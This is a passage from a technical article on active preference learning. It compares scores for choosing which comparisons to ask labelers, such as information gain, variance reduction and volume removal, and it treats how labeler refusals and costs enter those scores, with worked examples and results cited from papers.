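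Bıyık and colleagues read the two terms as two kinds of uncertainty. H(Y | D) is the learner's uncertainty about what the labeler will say. The average of H(Y | w) is the labeler's own uncertainty, or how close to random the choice would be even if the true reward were known. The best query has an answer that the learner can't predict but the labeler can give without trouble. The researchers call such questions easy, and participants in their user study also found them easy.

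For both P and Q, the learner's uncertainty about the answer is one bit. The labeler's uncertainty is 0.53 bits on P, where the answers are 88% reliable, and 0.28 bits on Q, where they are 95% reliable. The information gain is the difference, 0.47 bits for P and 0.72 bits for Q, so Q ranks higher. Expected variance reduction ranked P higher, at 2.32 compared with 0.82 for Q.

The rankings differ because entropy doesn't depend on how far apart a weight's possible values are. Each weight has two equally likely values, and learning which is correct removes one bit of entropy whether the values are −1 and +1 or −1,000 and +1,000. But learning whether a weight is −2 or +2 removes four times as much variance as learning whether it is −1 or +1.

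The right ranking depends on the loss function. If the loss grows with the square of the error in the weights as they are scaled, P is the better query. But if the scale of the features is arbitrary, P's lead is too, as the change of units showed. Information gain stays at 0.47 and 0.72 in any units because it depends only on the probabilities of the answers, but it counts important and trivial bits equally.

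### D-optimal design, disagreement and volume removal

D-optimal design minimizes the determinant of the covariance matrix S. This is the same as minimizing the volume of the ellipsoid that contains the plausible weights. With a normal posterior, a comparison multiplies the determinant of S⁻¹ by 1 + s xᵀSx. The score in bits is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\big(1 + s\,x^\top S x\big)$$

Under the normal approximation, the D-optimal score is also the information gain. The term xᵀSx is the variance of the query's own reward gap, so the best pairs have a very uncertain gap and an answer that could go either way. The A-optimal score depends on the units because its numerator has |Sx|² in place of xᵀSx. In the running example, the D-optimal scores are 0.50 for P and 0.85 for Q, fairly close to the exact information gains.

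*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* describes D-optimal design as especially popular in recent work on choosing comparisons for language models. A related criterion, G-optimal design, minimizes the largest variance among the predicted gaps.

Ensemble disagreement, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, is the variance of the predicted probabilities across K reward models:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(q_k - p)^2 = p(1-p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k(1-q_k)$$

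Like information gain, the right-hand side subtracts the labeler's uncertainty from the learner's, but it measures uncertainty by q(1 − q) instead of the entropy h(q). Disagreement also limits the share of any quantity T's variance that an answer is expected to remove. That share is at most the disagreement divided by p(1 − p), because the expected reduction is the squared covariance of T with the predicted probability, divided by p(1 − p), and a squared covariance can't exceed the product of the two variances. For P the disagreement is 0.145, so the limit is 0.145/0.25 = 58%, which is exactly the share of weight 1's variance that an answer removes. For Q the limit is 82%, and an answer again reaches it.

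Disagreement is therefore a sounder rule than its reputation suggests, provided that the ensemble represents the posterior well. However, it doesn't indicate which quantities an answer would help to estimate, since two queries can have equal disagreement even if one concerns an important feature and the other a trivial one. Three networks trained on a few hundred answers may also be a poor sample of the posterior. This is one reason disagreement can be misleadingly high on a near-tie, and any other score computed from the same networks would have the same problem.

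Volume removal, the rule that Sadigh and colleagues used for driving in 2017, has a more basic flaw. An answer y multiplies the weight of each reward model by the probability that the model gave to y. Before rescaling, the total weight falls from 1 to P(y), so the answer removes 1 − P(y). Averaged over the two possible answers, the amount removed is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

The score 2p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of one half when p = 0.5, whatever the reason for the even odds. If the two clips are identical, every reward model gives each answer a probability of one half, so the pair gets the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues prove the same for a choice among K clips. The expected removal is then at most 1 minus the sum of the squared answer probabilities. Because the probabilities add up to one, their squares add up to at least 1/K, so the score can't exceed 1 − 1/K. A query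 that shows the same clip K times reaches that limit, even though its answer reveals nothing about the labeler's preferences.

Expected variance reduction avoids this because it multiplies the same factor, p(1 − p), by the squared distance between μ_A and μ_B, which is zero for identical clips. Information gain is also zero for these clips, because the labeler's uncertainty cancels the learner's.

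| Score | P | Q | Two identical clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected variance reduction, weights | 2.32 | 0.82 | 0 |
| The same, after feature 1 doubles | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Expected variance reduction, gaps of P and Q | 1.16 | 3.69 | 0 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0 |
| D-optimal score (bits) | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0 |
| Volume removal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

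Real programs rarely showed people identical clips, because they searched for the best query with numerical methods that tend to stop at a local optimum. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal worked in practice because these methods missed its true maximum. It still produced questions that were nearly as useless as comparing identical clips. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second might be ideal for a robot, volume removal leads it to ask whether a person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would halve the possibilities if people could see the difference. Offering an "About Equal" answer stops identical clips from being the optimum, but in simulations information gain still learned faster.

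Ellis and colleagues, a team that includes Bıyık, wrote in 2024 that greedy selection by information gain has no known guarantee of coming close to the best possible sequence of queries. Bıyık and colleagues had offered a proof of this supposed advantage in 2019, but it relies on queries having diminishing returns, which is true of a set chosen in advance. When each query depends on the previous answers, a surprising answer can make a later query worth more than before. In the running example, if the labeler answers A to P and then B to the same query, the learner returns to its starting point, where P is as informative as it was at first.

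### Are near-ties the best questions or the worst?

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* begins with the intuition that a learner should ask about pairs with a small reward gap because they are the most ambiguous. This seems to contradict the case for easy questions.

The paper's goal is to identify the better segment in every pair of a fixed collection. All errors count equally, whether the gap is huge or tiny. Answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, no pair is exactly tied, and the learner can ask about the same pair many times and get an independent answer each time. For each pair, the learner keeps a confidence interval for the reward gap. Once the interval excludes zero, the winner is known and further questions about the pair are unnecessary. The greedy version of the method asks about the pair with the largest value of

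$$(\text{half-width of the interval}) - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

This is how far the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. D-optimal and G-optimal design depend on an interval's width but not its location, so they can lead a learner to keep asking about a pair whose winner is already clear.

The number of answers needed to settle a pair grows as one over the square of its gap. Suppose there are d pairs, each depending on a different weight, and all the gaps are 1 except the last, which is a small ε. A G-optimal learner divides its questions about equally among the pairs until the hardest one is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² answers. The greedy method drops the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With ten pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is roughly 1,000 answers against 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

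These figures also show why other researchers avoid near-ties. Suppose a pair's gap is either −0.1 or +0.1, with equal probability. The labeler picks the better segment 52.5% of the time, so an answer carries about 0.002 bits and removes 0.25% of the variance of the gap. The learner needs about 540 answers on average before one segment has been picked 30 more times than the other, which would make it as sure of the winner as a single answer to Q would. A learner that chose queries by information gain or expected variance reduction would ask about this pair only when almost no other query was worth asking.

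Those 540 answers are necessary if every winner has to be right, but they are probably a waste if the reward model will train a policy, because choosing the wrong segment loses only 0.1 in reward, whereas the wrong choice on Q loses 3. Lindner and colleagues similarly argue that it matters little which of several policies is best if they all have similar returns. *Towards Optimality* counters that a reward model should do more than find the winner. A model that ranks the best of three replies first may still confuse the other two.

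The two approaches conflict less at the start of learning, because a pair can look like a near-tie to the learner without being one for the labeler. For example, before any answers, the learner's expected gap on Q is zero, but the true gap is 3 in one direction or the other and the labeler rarely errs. Both approaches give such a pair a high score. They disagree later, when the learner has good evidence that a gap really is small.

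*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* also shows the risk of choosing queries by small gaps alone. In one experiment with 100 artificial pairs and 15 features, 40 of the pairs had small gaps and, apart from those gaps, varied along a single shared direction. A learner that always asked about the smallest estimated gap concentrated on these 40 pairs, gathered little evidence about the other directions, and did much worse than every other method, including random choice.

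On real data, the greedy method predicted people's choices better than five other rules. The data were comparisons of chatbot replies from a dataset by Anthropic, and the learner fitted a linear reward to features from a small, frozen language model. D-optimal design did well early but then fell behind. Choosing the pair with the smallest estimated gap was slow at first, though it nearly caught up. Combining the two signals seems to help. But each pair in the dataset has one fixed label, so the experiment couldn't test asking about the same pair repeatedly, which the theory depends on.

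Near-ties are worth asking about when the goal is the ranking itself, labels are plentiful, and people answer honestly and independently each time. Easy questions are better when few labels are available and large errors matter most. The case for easy questions is stronger with real labelers, who may guess or decline to answer when they can't see a difference.

### Comparisons for a later decision

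A learner may also collect comparisons to make one particular decision later. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) want to decide which of several language models should handle each kind of prompt. When a prompt arrives, their method randomly picks two models for a person or an AI judge to compare, with probability proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that one model beats the other on that prompt. A pair with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25 and a pair with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.09, so the first pair is almost three times as likely to be picked.

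Apart from a factor of two, this is the volume removal score, which measures how noisy the answers are rather than how much the learner has left to find out. The score does less harm here because the method never compares a model with itself and samples pairs at random instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. The aim is also different, since the learner needs to estimate how often each model wins, and evenly matched pairs take more comparisons to estimate well. But a truly evenly matched pair still has a weight of 0.25 after ten thousand comparisons. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their rule ignores how many comparisons a pair has already had and never stops sampling models that have clearly lost.

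They tested the rule by replaying existing comparisons. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, the resulting choice of models agreed with nearly 80% of the recorded preferences after 100 comparisons, while uniform sampling did little better than chance. The rule also clearly outperformed uniform sampling on about 33,000 comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena. On newer data from the same project, with five strong models, it did no better than uniform sampling, and neither did much better than chance. When every contest is close to even, all the weights are nearly equal, so the rule samples almost uniformly.

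*Asking Smarter Questions* changes the prior and keeps the same score. A person first demonstrates a task to a robot, such as carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. Demonstrators can't attend to everything, so they may steer carefully around the laptop but pay little attention to their distance from the person. A standard learner treats the demonstrations as evidence about both, so it can become confident but wrong about the distance. The method estimates which features the demonstrations covered poorly and uses a flat prior for the weights of those features. It keeps what the robot learned about the well-covered features and pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. Ordinary information gain then favors questions about the neglected features because their weights are uncertain. Expected variance reduction should do the same, since a flat prior has a large variance.

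In simulation, the new prior raised the reward of the robot's top-ranked behaviour by 13% over the standard method after five queries and by 11% after ten. It also beat a learner that kept the original posterior but selected queries for information gain about the neglected weights alone. The better target was not enough for that learner because, when a posterior is wrongly confident about a weight, the predicted gain from a query about it is small. Every score in the table has this weakness, since each uses the learner's own posterior to predict how informative an answer would be.

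The researchers also tried telling people which feature the robot was unsure about. In a study with 12 participants, the new prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. The experimenters told the robot which features the demonstrations had neglected, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify them itself. In the simulations, it sometimes mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one. It then discarded what it had learned about that feature and needed more comparisons to relearn it.

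## How does the chance of getting an answer enter the score?

Labelers can press "skip" or "can't tell", so a query has three possible responses: A, B and no preference. The definition of expected variance reduction doesn't change. The learner works out the posterior that would follow each response and averages the three variances, weighting each by the probability of that response.

Let a be the answer probability and ∅ an abstention. Suppose that the labeler declines the query with probability 1 − a, whatever the true reward weights are. Bayes' rule then gives

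$$p(w \mid D, \varnothing) = \frac{(1-a)\,p(w \mid D)}{\int (1-a)\,p(w' \mid D)\,dw'} = p(w \mid D)$$

The factor 1 − a cancels, so an abstention leaves the posterior where it was. The variance keeps its current value with probability 1 − a, and with probability a it falls by the amount calculated earlier, on average. The expected fall is

$$\operatorname{Var}(w \mid D) - \Big[a\,\mathbb{E}_Y\big[\operatorname{Var}(w \mid D,Y)\big] + (1-a)\operatorname{Var}(w \mid D)\Big] = a \cdot \operatorname{EVR}$$

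The product rule multiplies the variance reduction expected from an answer by the probability of getting one. This adds one multiplication to the line of the sampling program that computes the score. Information gain is multiplied by the same probability, because an abstention changes neither the variance nor the entropy.

The answer probability can vary from query to query, since people may decline often when a clip is too dark to see or a reply is in a language they can't read. But for any one query, it has to be the same under every reward model the posterior allows. This condition fails if a labeler prefers a rude reply but is embarrassed to choose it and presses "skip" instead. Skips are then more common under reward models that favor the rude reply, so each skip is evidence about the reward. The condition also fails if people decline because the two segments seem equally good.

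The learner rarely has an exact value for a, the probability that the labeler answers. If it gives 0.2 and 0.4 equal probability, it can use their average, 0.3, because the score is proportional to a. This shortcut requires the learner's uncertainty about a to be independent of its uncertainty about the reward.

### The running example with refusals

Suppose the labeler answers query P with probability 0.3 and query Q with probability 0.9. An answer to P would reduce the variance by 2.32 on average, and an answer to Q by 0.82. Multiplying each reduction by the probability of an answer gives 0.70 for P and 0.74 for Q, so the learner asks Q first, even though an answer to P would remove more variance.

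P ranks first by expected variance reduction whenever its answer probability is more than about 35% of Q's, which here means above 0.32. The scores are so close that an error of a few hundredths in the estimated probability can reverse the order, but choosing the wrong query would then lose little variance reduction. Information gain already favored Q, and accounting for refusals widens the gap, giving 0.14 bits for P and 0.65 for Q.

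If the labeler answers Q, asking Q again would score only 0.07, so the product rule selects P next.

If the labeler declines Q, the posterior and every score stay the same, so a learner with fixed answer probabilities would immediately ask Q again. That makes sense if the labeler was briefly distracted and the next attempt has another 90% chance of getting an answer. In that case, Q would take 1.1 attempts per answer on average, and P would take 3.3. But if the labeler declined because they can't read a reply, they still won't be able to read it a minute later. The learner then has to lower Q's answer probability after the refusal, or it will keep asking Q indefinitely.

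### Counting the labeler's time

The product rule measures progress per question, which is the right unit if every question takes equally long. If times differ, the learner can divide by the expected time. Let t_ans be the time an answer takes and t_ref the time a refusal takes. The expected reduction per second is

$$\frac{a \cdot \operatorname{EVR}}{a\,t_{\text{ans}} + (1-a)\,t_{\text{ref}}}$$

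When an answer and a refusal take the same time, this is the product rule divided by a constant. When a refusal takes no time, the answer probability a cancels, leaving EVR / t_ans, so it has no effect on the ranking.

Suppose an answer to either P or Q takes four seconds. The table gives the expected variance reduction per second for several refusal times.

| Time taken by a refusal | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
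| 0 seconds | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 1 second | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 4 seconds | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 8 seconds | 0.10 | 0.17 |

In the running example, Q ranks first only if a refusal takes more than about 3.6 seconds, nearly as long as an answer. The reversal in ranking therefore depends on how long a refusal takes as well as on the answer probabilities.

A refusal takes little time when the labeler can recognise at a glance that a question is outside their knowledge, or when the interface lets them skip before both clips have finished. If the employer pays only for completed labels, a refusal is also cheap, though it still takes the labeler's time. A refusal can take longer than an answer if the labeler replays two similar clips several times before giving up. Fang, Zhu and Zhang (2012), in *Active Learning from Oracle with Knowledge Blind Spot*, point out that even "I don't know" may take effort, because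 the person has examined the item.

The alternative to dividing by the cost is to subtract it:

$$a \cdot \operatorname{EVR} - \lambda\big[a\,t_{\text{ans}} + (1-a)\,t_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

Here λ converts seconds of the labeler's time into units of variance. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for software assistants that decide when to act and when to ask, defines the value of a question in the same form. This value is the expected value of the situation after the answer, minus its current value and the burden of asking, so a question whose answer would change nothing can't have a positive value.

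Subtraction also gives a rule for when to stop asking. If every response takes four seconds and λ = 0.1, P scores 0.30 and Q scores 0.34. If λ = 0.2, both scores are negative, so the learner should ask neither query. A ratio is never negative, so it gives no stopping rule unless the designer sets a minimum. Its advantage is that it doesn't need λ, which converts time into units of variance and is therefore hard to set and has to change whenever the units of the features do.

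The two forms can rank queries differently. Suppose one query is expected to reduce the variance by 0.9 and takes ten seconds, while another is expected to reduce it by 0.2 and takes one second. The ratio favors the short query, at 0.2 per second against 0.09. With λ = 0.02, subtraction favors the long one, at 0.70 against 0.18. Ranking by the ratio is better when there are plenty of short queries about different weights, because ten of them would reduce the variance by 2.0 in the same ten seconds. If there is only one short query and the budget is eleven seconds, the long query alone would reduce the variance more than the short one alone, and the learner has time for both.

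Dividing a query's value by the effort it takes can also work very badly when some queries take almost no effort. *Distance-Penalized Active Learning Using Quantile Search* (2015) studies how a vehicle can take water samples to find the edge of a low-oxygen zone in Lake Erie. A sample's value is its information about where the edge lies, and the effort is the distance to the sampling point. The researchers found that dividing value by distance performed poorly, so they used subtraction with a tuned weight instead.

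They don't explain the failure, but a short calculation suggests a reason. Suppose the vehicle is at one end of the stretch that contains the edge, the stretch is one unit long, and samples have no errors. Sampling halfway along the stretch yields 1 bit, or 2 bits per unit traveled. A step of 10% yields 0.47 bits, or 4.7 per unit, and a step of 1% yields 0.08 bits, or 8.1 per unit. The ratio keeps rising as the step shrinks, so the vehicle would creep along and take endless samples. Comparisons are less prone to this problem because watching two clips always takes some time. A designer who sets the cost of a refusal near zero should still include the second or two the labeler spends loading and reading the question.

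### Reluctant labelers

Donmez and Carbonell brought answer probabilities and costs together in 2008 under the name proactive learning. Active learning usually assumed a single labeler who always answers, is never wrong and charges a fixed price. They dropped these assumptions one at a time and gave each case its own score. Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, set out the three scores and tested them again. V is the estimated value of a label:

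- for a reluctant labeler, the answer probability times V, divided by what the learner has spent so far on trying to get that item labeled;
- for a labeler who makes mistakes, the probability of a correct label times V, divided by the cost;
- for labelers whose prices vary, V minus the cost.

The score for a reluctant labeler is the product rule, but with a cost that accumulates over attempts. Each failed attempt increases the denominator and lowers the score, so the learner eventually moves on to something else. Strictly, money already spent shouldn't affect the next choice. A refusal matters because it suggests that the next attempt will also fail, and lowering the answer probability would express that directly. Dividing by the accumulated cost is a rough substitute, though it does prevent the endless repetition described above.

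V was high for an item if the classifier was uncertain about it and about many similar items. To estimate answer probabilities, the learner used part of its budget on items near cluster centers, on the assumption that the labeler would treat each item's neighbors the same way. In Wray and Zilberstein's version, an item right next to an answered one has an answer probability of 0.73, an item right next to a declined one has 0.27, and distant items approach 0.5.

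Their hardest test, which shows the weakness of separate scores, had three labelers. The first always answers correctly but charges 1. The other two charge 0.01 each. The second answers half the time but is right only 1% of the time, and the third is right half the time but answers only 1% of the time. With V set to 1 and no earlier attempts, the scores are as follows.

| Score | Reliable, price 1 | Usually wrong, price 0.01 | Rarely answers, price 0.01 |
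|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability × V / cost | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Probability correct × V / cost | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| V − cost | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Both probabilities × V / cost | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The original scores all pick a bad labeler, but multiplying V by both probabilities picks the reliable one. Wray and Zilberstein use this combined score to decide the order in which to label items. They then plan which labeler to ask with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning when the situation can't be fully observed. The program tracks how many of the labels collected so far are probably correct. On two standard datasets, one of incomes and one of spam emails, their method matched or beat the original scores when only one assumption failed, and clearly beat them when labelers were reluctant, made mistakes and charged different prices all at once.

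A learner that scores comparisons by expected variance reduction multiplies the reduction it expects from an answer by the probability that the labeler gives one. It needs no other factor for mistakes, because the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for them by moving the posterior mean less when an answer is unreliable.

### Objects that nobody can name

Fang and colleagues also use the product rule, to train classifiers when the labeler lacks some of the necessary knowledge. They call the items that the labeler can't label a "knowledge blind spot", and score each item by multiplying the probability that it lies outside the blind spot by the entropy of its predicted label. A second classifier, trained on which items the labeler has answered and which were declined, estimates that probability.

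In a test on breast cancer diagnoses, the best of these second classifiers obtained the most labels for a given number of questions. Nearly every version produced a more accurate diagnostic classifier than random selection did. But Fang and colleagues attributed this mainly to active learning itself, and they didn't compare their score with plain entropy, so the test doesn't show how much the extra factor contributed.

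*Active Learning and Discovery of Object Categories in the Presence of Unnameable Instances* (Käding, Freytag and colleagues, 2015) studies programs that ask people to name the objects in images. People decline to answer when an image shows no proper object, only blur or parts of several things. They also decline when it shows a real object that they can't name or don't care about, such as a stranger in the background of a photo of friends.

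Their starting point is the expected model output change. For each label that an image might receive, the program estimates how much the classifier's outputs would change across all the data, and then averages over the labels. If the person declines, no training example arrives, so the outputs don't change. With ρ as the probability of a refusal, the score is

$$(1-\rho)\cdot(\text{expected change given a label}) + \rho \cdot 0$$

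This is the same argument as for variance, with a different measure of progress. It also justifies the product rule better than Fang and colleagues did. Käding and colleagues object that the earlier work assumed zero entropy for items in the blind spot, which is unlikely to hold. An unfamiliar object may leave the classifier very uncertain. A refusal reduces the learner's gain from asking to zero, however uncertain the label remains.

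In practice, their program learns from refusals. It trains one classifier to predict them and also adds each declined image as a negative example for every known category, such as cup or cat. This is sensible for naming objects, but the formula gives refusals zero value, so the score understates the value of asking about images that may be declined. A comparison has no equally obvious negative label, since declining to choose between two clips doesn't make either of them bad.

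The experiments used handwritten digits mixed with scrambled images, faces of nine people mixed with those of 400 strangers, and image segments of animals mixed with segments of other objects and background. Each run began with two known categories and five examples of each. The table gives accuracy after 100 queries, averaged over 100 runs.

| Rule for choosing images | Digits | Faces | Animals |
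|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87% | 62% | 41% |
| Largest predictive variance | 19% | 33% | 43% |
| Smallest lead of the top category over the next | 50% | 81% | 38% |
| Käding and colleagues' full method | 93% | 88% | 50% |

The variance rule did so badly on digits because it mostly picked scrambled images. Nobody could label them, so the classifier stayed uncertain about them and the rule kept picking more. The main danger of combining uncertainty with refusals is that the items that look most informative may be the ones nobody can judge.

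The full method also gives extra weight to images with many close neighbors, assuming that junk images are rare and unlike one another. This weighting alone did poorly on the animal segments, where much of the background looked alike, and adding the refusal model gave the best result. But the refusal model and the negative examples were added at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the product rule alone.

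### Rewarding the learner for finding out who answers

The product rule gives a refusal no value, although a refusal can help the learner choose better questions later by showing what the labeler won't judge. *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that gives this information value too. The method selects items to label from a fixed pool, and refusals count towards a budget of N questions. It assumes that each item has a fixed true label and that the labeler's decision to decline an item is permanent, so asking twice is pointless.

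The learner keeps two posteriors. One covers h, the possible classifiers. The other covers r, the possible abstention rates, where r(x) is the probability that the labeler declines item x. The two are independent at the start. If the labeler gives label y to item x, both change:

$$p(h) \leftarrow \frac{p(h)\,P(h(x)=y)}{Z_1}, \qquad p(r) \leftarrow \frac{p(r)\,(1-r(x))}{Z_2}$$

If the labeler declines, only the abstention posterior changes:

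$$p(r) \leftarrow \frac{p(r)\,r(x)}{Z_3}$$

Each Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The 2019 listing of the algorithm misprints the abstention posterior as the classifier's posterior in the line for refusals. The explanation in the text is correct, as is the listing in an earlier version, *Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2017).

Suppose a labeler declines clips filmed at night either 20% or 80% of the time, and both rates start out equally likely. The estimated answer probability is 0.5. After one refusal, the probability that the labeler declines 80% of the time rises to 0.8, and the answer probability for other night clips falls to 0.32. After an answer, it would rise to 0.68. One response therefore changes the scores of every similar query, even if the learner discovers nothing about the reward.

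To choose an item, the learner averages r(x) over the posterior. Call this average r, and let p_y be the current probability of label y. The chosen item maximizes

$$1 - r^2 - (1-r)^2 \sum_y p_y^2$$

This score is volume removal with a refusal treated as one more label. If the labeler declines with probability r, and gives label y with probability p_y when they do answer, the score is 1 − r² − (1 − r)² Σ_y p_y².

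For a two-way label with even odds, the p_y² sum to one half. The table compares the criterion with the product rule applied to the same measure, which gives (1 − r) × 0.5.

| Abstention rate r | Nguyen and colleagues' criterion | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The product rule's score falls steadily as the refusal probability r increases. The criterion's score rises to its maximum at r = 1/3, where the two labels and a refusal are equally likely, and then falls. Under the criterion, an item the labeler will probably decline (r = 2/3) scores as high as one the labeler is certain to answer.

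Splitting the criterion into two parts shows where the extra value comes from:

$$2r(1-r) + (1-r)^2\Big(1 - \sum_y p_y^2\Big)$$

The left-hand term is the value of finding out whether the labeler will respond, and the right-hand term is the value of the label. At r = 1/3, the left-hand term contributes 0.44 of the total 0.67. This term remains even if the label is already certain, so an item with a known label and a 50% chance of the labeler declining scores 0.5. A completely unpredictable label from a labeler who is sure to answer gets the same score.

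In the running example, the criterion gives 0.47 for P and 0.59 for Q, so it agrees with the product rule. But like volume removal, it rewards unpredictable responses even when they aren't useful. Two identical clips that people decline to compare a third of the time would score 0.67, the highest value any two-way comparison can reach. If a labeler skipped a random third of all questions, the criterion would give every item the bonus for unpredictable refusals, even after the learner knew the skip rate exactly.

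This is less strange under Nguyen and colleagues' assumptions. If every item has a fixed label and a fixed abstention decision, any response rules out some of the possible combinations of labels and abstention decisions across the pool. That doesn't necessarily help to classify new items.

### What the guarantee covers

Nguyen and colleagues prove that their greedy method achieves more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best average value any strategy could reach with the same number of questions. The proof uses diminishing returns, meaning that a question rules out less, on average, when the learner already has more responses. Volume removal has this property even when later questions depend on earlier responses.

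The guarantee applies to the share of possible labelings and abstention patterns that the responses rule out, weighted by their prior probability. It doesn't cover the classifier's accuracy or the number of labels obtained. It is also an average that assumes the true labels and refusals come from the learner's own priors, so it doesn't protect a learner whose priors are badly wrong.

The bound is also easy to meet. The share ruled out can't exceed 1, so any method that averages more than 0.63 satisfies it. If the labeler always answers, two unrelated labels with even odds rule out 75% of the possibilities. With a budget of hundreds of questions, random selection would usually meet the bound too. The theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer this criterion to the product rule.

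A second version of the method guards against the worst case. It chooses the item whose most likely response has the lowest probability:

$$\min_x \max\Big\{r,\ (1-r)\max_y p_y\Big\}$$

For an even two-way label, this is also best at r = 1/3. The same 63% guarantee applies to the share ruled out under the worst combination of labels and refusals.

### Three reasons to decline

The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart pairs of topics in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts. They compared both versions of the method with random selection and with ordinary active learning that ignored refusals. They measured average test accuracy over the first 300 queries and repeated each run ten times with different random seeds. Because the posts had more than 61,000 features, they used the single most probable classifier and abstention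 model instead of averaging over the posteriors, which is another reason not to treat the results as a test of the theorem.

In one experiment, the classifier had to separate posts about motorcycles from posts about baseball, but the pool of 1,322 posts also included other subjects, such as computers, which the labeler declined to label. Both versions of the method consistently beat the alternatives when more than 40% of the pool was irrelevant. These refusals fit the assumption behind the method, because whether a post is off-topic doesn't depend on where the boundary between motorcycles and baseball lies.

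In another experiment, the labeler declined the easy posts. The researchers simulated this by training a classifier on all the data and withholding the labels of the posts it was most confident about. They suggest medical screening as a real example, since doctors often screen only high-risk patients and have no test results for the rest. Across four pairs of topics, the method worked very well when the labeler declined more than half the posts. At low refusal rates the advantage shrank, because learning the pattern of refusals used more questions than it saved.

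The weakest results came when the labeler declined the hard posts, those closest to the boundary between topics. The method beat the alternatives only when the labeler declined between 20% and 40% of the pool. Outside that range, neither it nor ordinary active learning did much better than random selection. An uncertainty score ranks hard posts highest, so the learner keeps requesting labels it won't get. The refusals also break the independence assumption, because they depend on the same boundary that the classifier is being trained to find. In preference queries, the closest equivalent to a hard post is a near-tie between the two options.

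The method did much better when it started with a good estimate of the abstention rates. It then beat the alternatives even on hard posts, and at most refusal rates on easy ones. With off-topic posts, it was ahead from 30% instead of 40%. But the researchers got this estimate by fitting a model to the labeler's decisions on the whole training set, which a learner wouldn't have before asking its first question. They suggest using the labeler's earlier work instead.

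## When do people decline to choose, and can a learner predict it?

The product rule needs the probability that the labeler will answer each candidate query, but with a new labeler the learner has no past responses from which to estimate it. The learner can still predict refusals if they follow a pattern, and that pattern depends on why people decline.

### Six reasons to decline

| Reason | Example | What would predict it |
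|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | Two robots walk equally well | A small reward gap |
| Both bad | Both robots fall over at once | Two low rewards |
| Incomparable merits | One reply is accurate but rude, the other kind but vague | Large feature differences that cancel out |
| Too little shown | The clip ends before the robot reaches the dial | Clip length, picture quality |
| Lack of expertise | Two replies about contract law | The topic and the labeler |
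| Fatigue | The 300th comparison of the day | Time since the last break |

The product rule assumes that whether a labeler declines has nothing to do with their reward. This assumption fails when they decline because the options are nearly tied, are both bad, or have merits that can't be compared, since these reasons depend on the reward. It usually holds when they decline because the clips are too short, they lack expertise, or they are tired.

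A near-tie and a pair with incomparable merits can have the same reward gap. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish them by using the total evidence for each option as well as the difference. In the first Walker query, a labeler with weights of 3 and 1 has 2.4 points of evidence for clip A, from distance, and 0.4 for clip B, from height. The labeler would be indifferent if the totals were 0.1 and 0.1, and torn if they were 3 and 3. The gap is zero in both cases, so a learner that uses only the gap can't tell them apart.

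People who are torn may decline even when both options are good. *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit* (2020) describes a study of doctors who would prescribe the only drug available for a condition. When a second drug was also available, some prescribed neither because they found it hard to decide between the two. Flanigan and Si reviewed interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices between kidney patients. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as hedging or discomfort, and eight did so on two or more of the choices. Someone who hesitates may still choose, though, so these figures don't give a refusal rate.

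McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, turned several reasons for declining into formulas and tested them. In their main survey, 132 people each made 40 choices between two hypothetical kidney patients, described by age, weekly alcoholic drinks and number of dependents. They could also ask for a coin flip, which counted as declining. The models give a score S to each of the three responses, and the probability of response r is

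$$P(r) = \frac{e^{S_r}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B} + e^{S_\varnothing}}$$

Here u is the person's reward for a patient and λ is a threshold. The researchers dropped the 26 people who never declined and fitted every model to each of the other 106.

| Why the person declines | Score for choosing A | Score for declining | Best fit for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two are nearly equal | u(A) − u(B) | λ | 29 people |
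| Neither is good enough | u(A) | λ | 8 |
| Both are attractive | u(A) | twice the lower reward, minus λ | 22 |
| One is far better | u(A) − u(B) | twice the size of the gap, minus λ | 11 |
| Neither wins on every feature | A's smallest lead on any feature | λ | 0 |

A neural network fit another 30 people best, and simpler baselines fit the remaining six best. Near-ties therefore explain many refusals, but far from all. The failure of the last model is only weak evidence against conflict as a reason for declining, because its formula ignores how strongly the other features favor one patient. These were also life-and-death choices, which people may decline to avoid responsibility. That motive is probably rarer when people compare clips of a robot.

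### Simulated labelers decline by different rules

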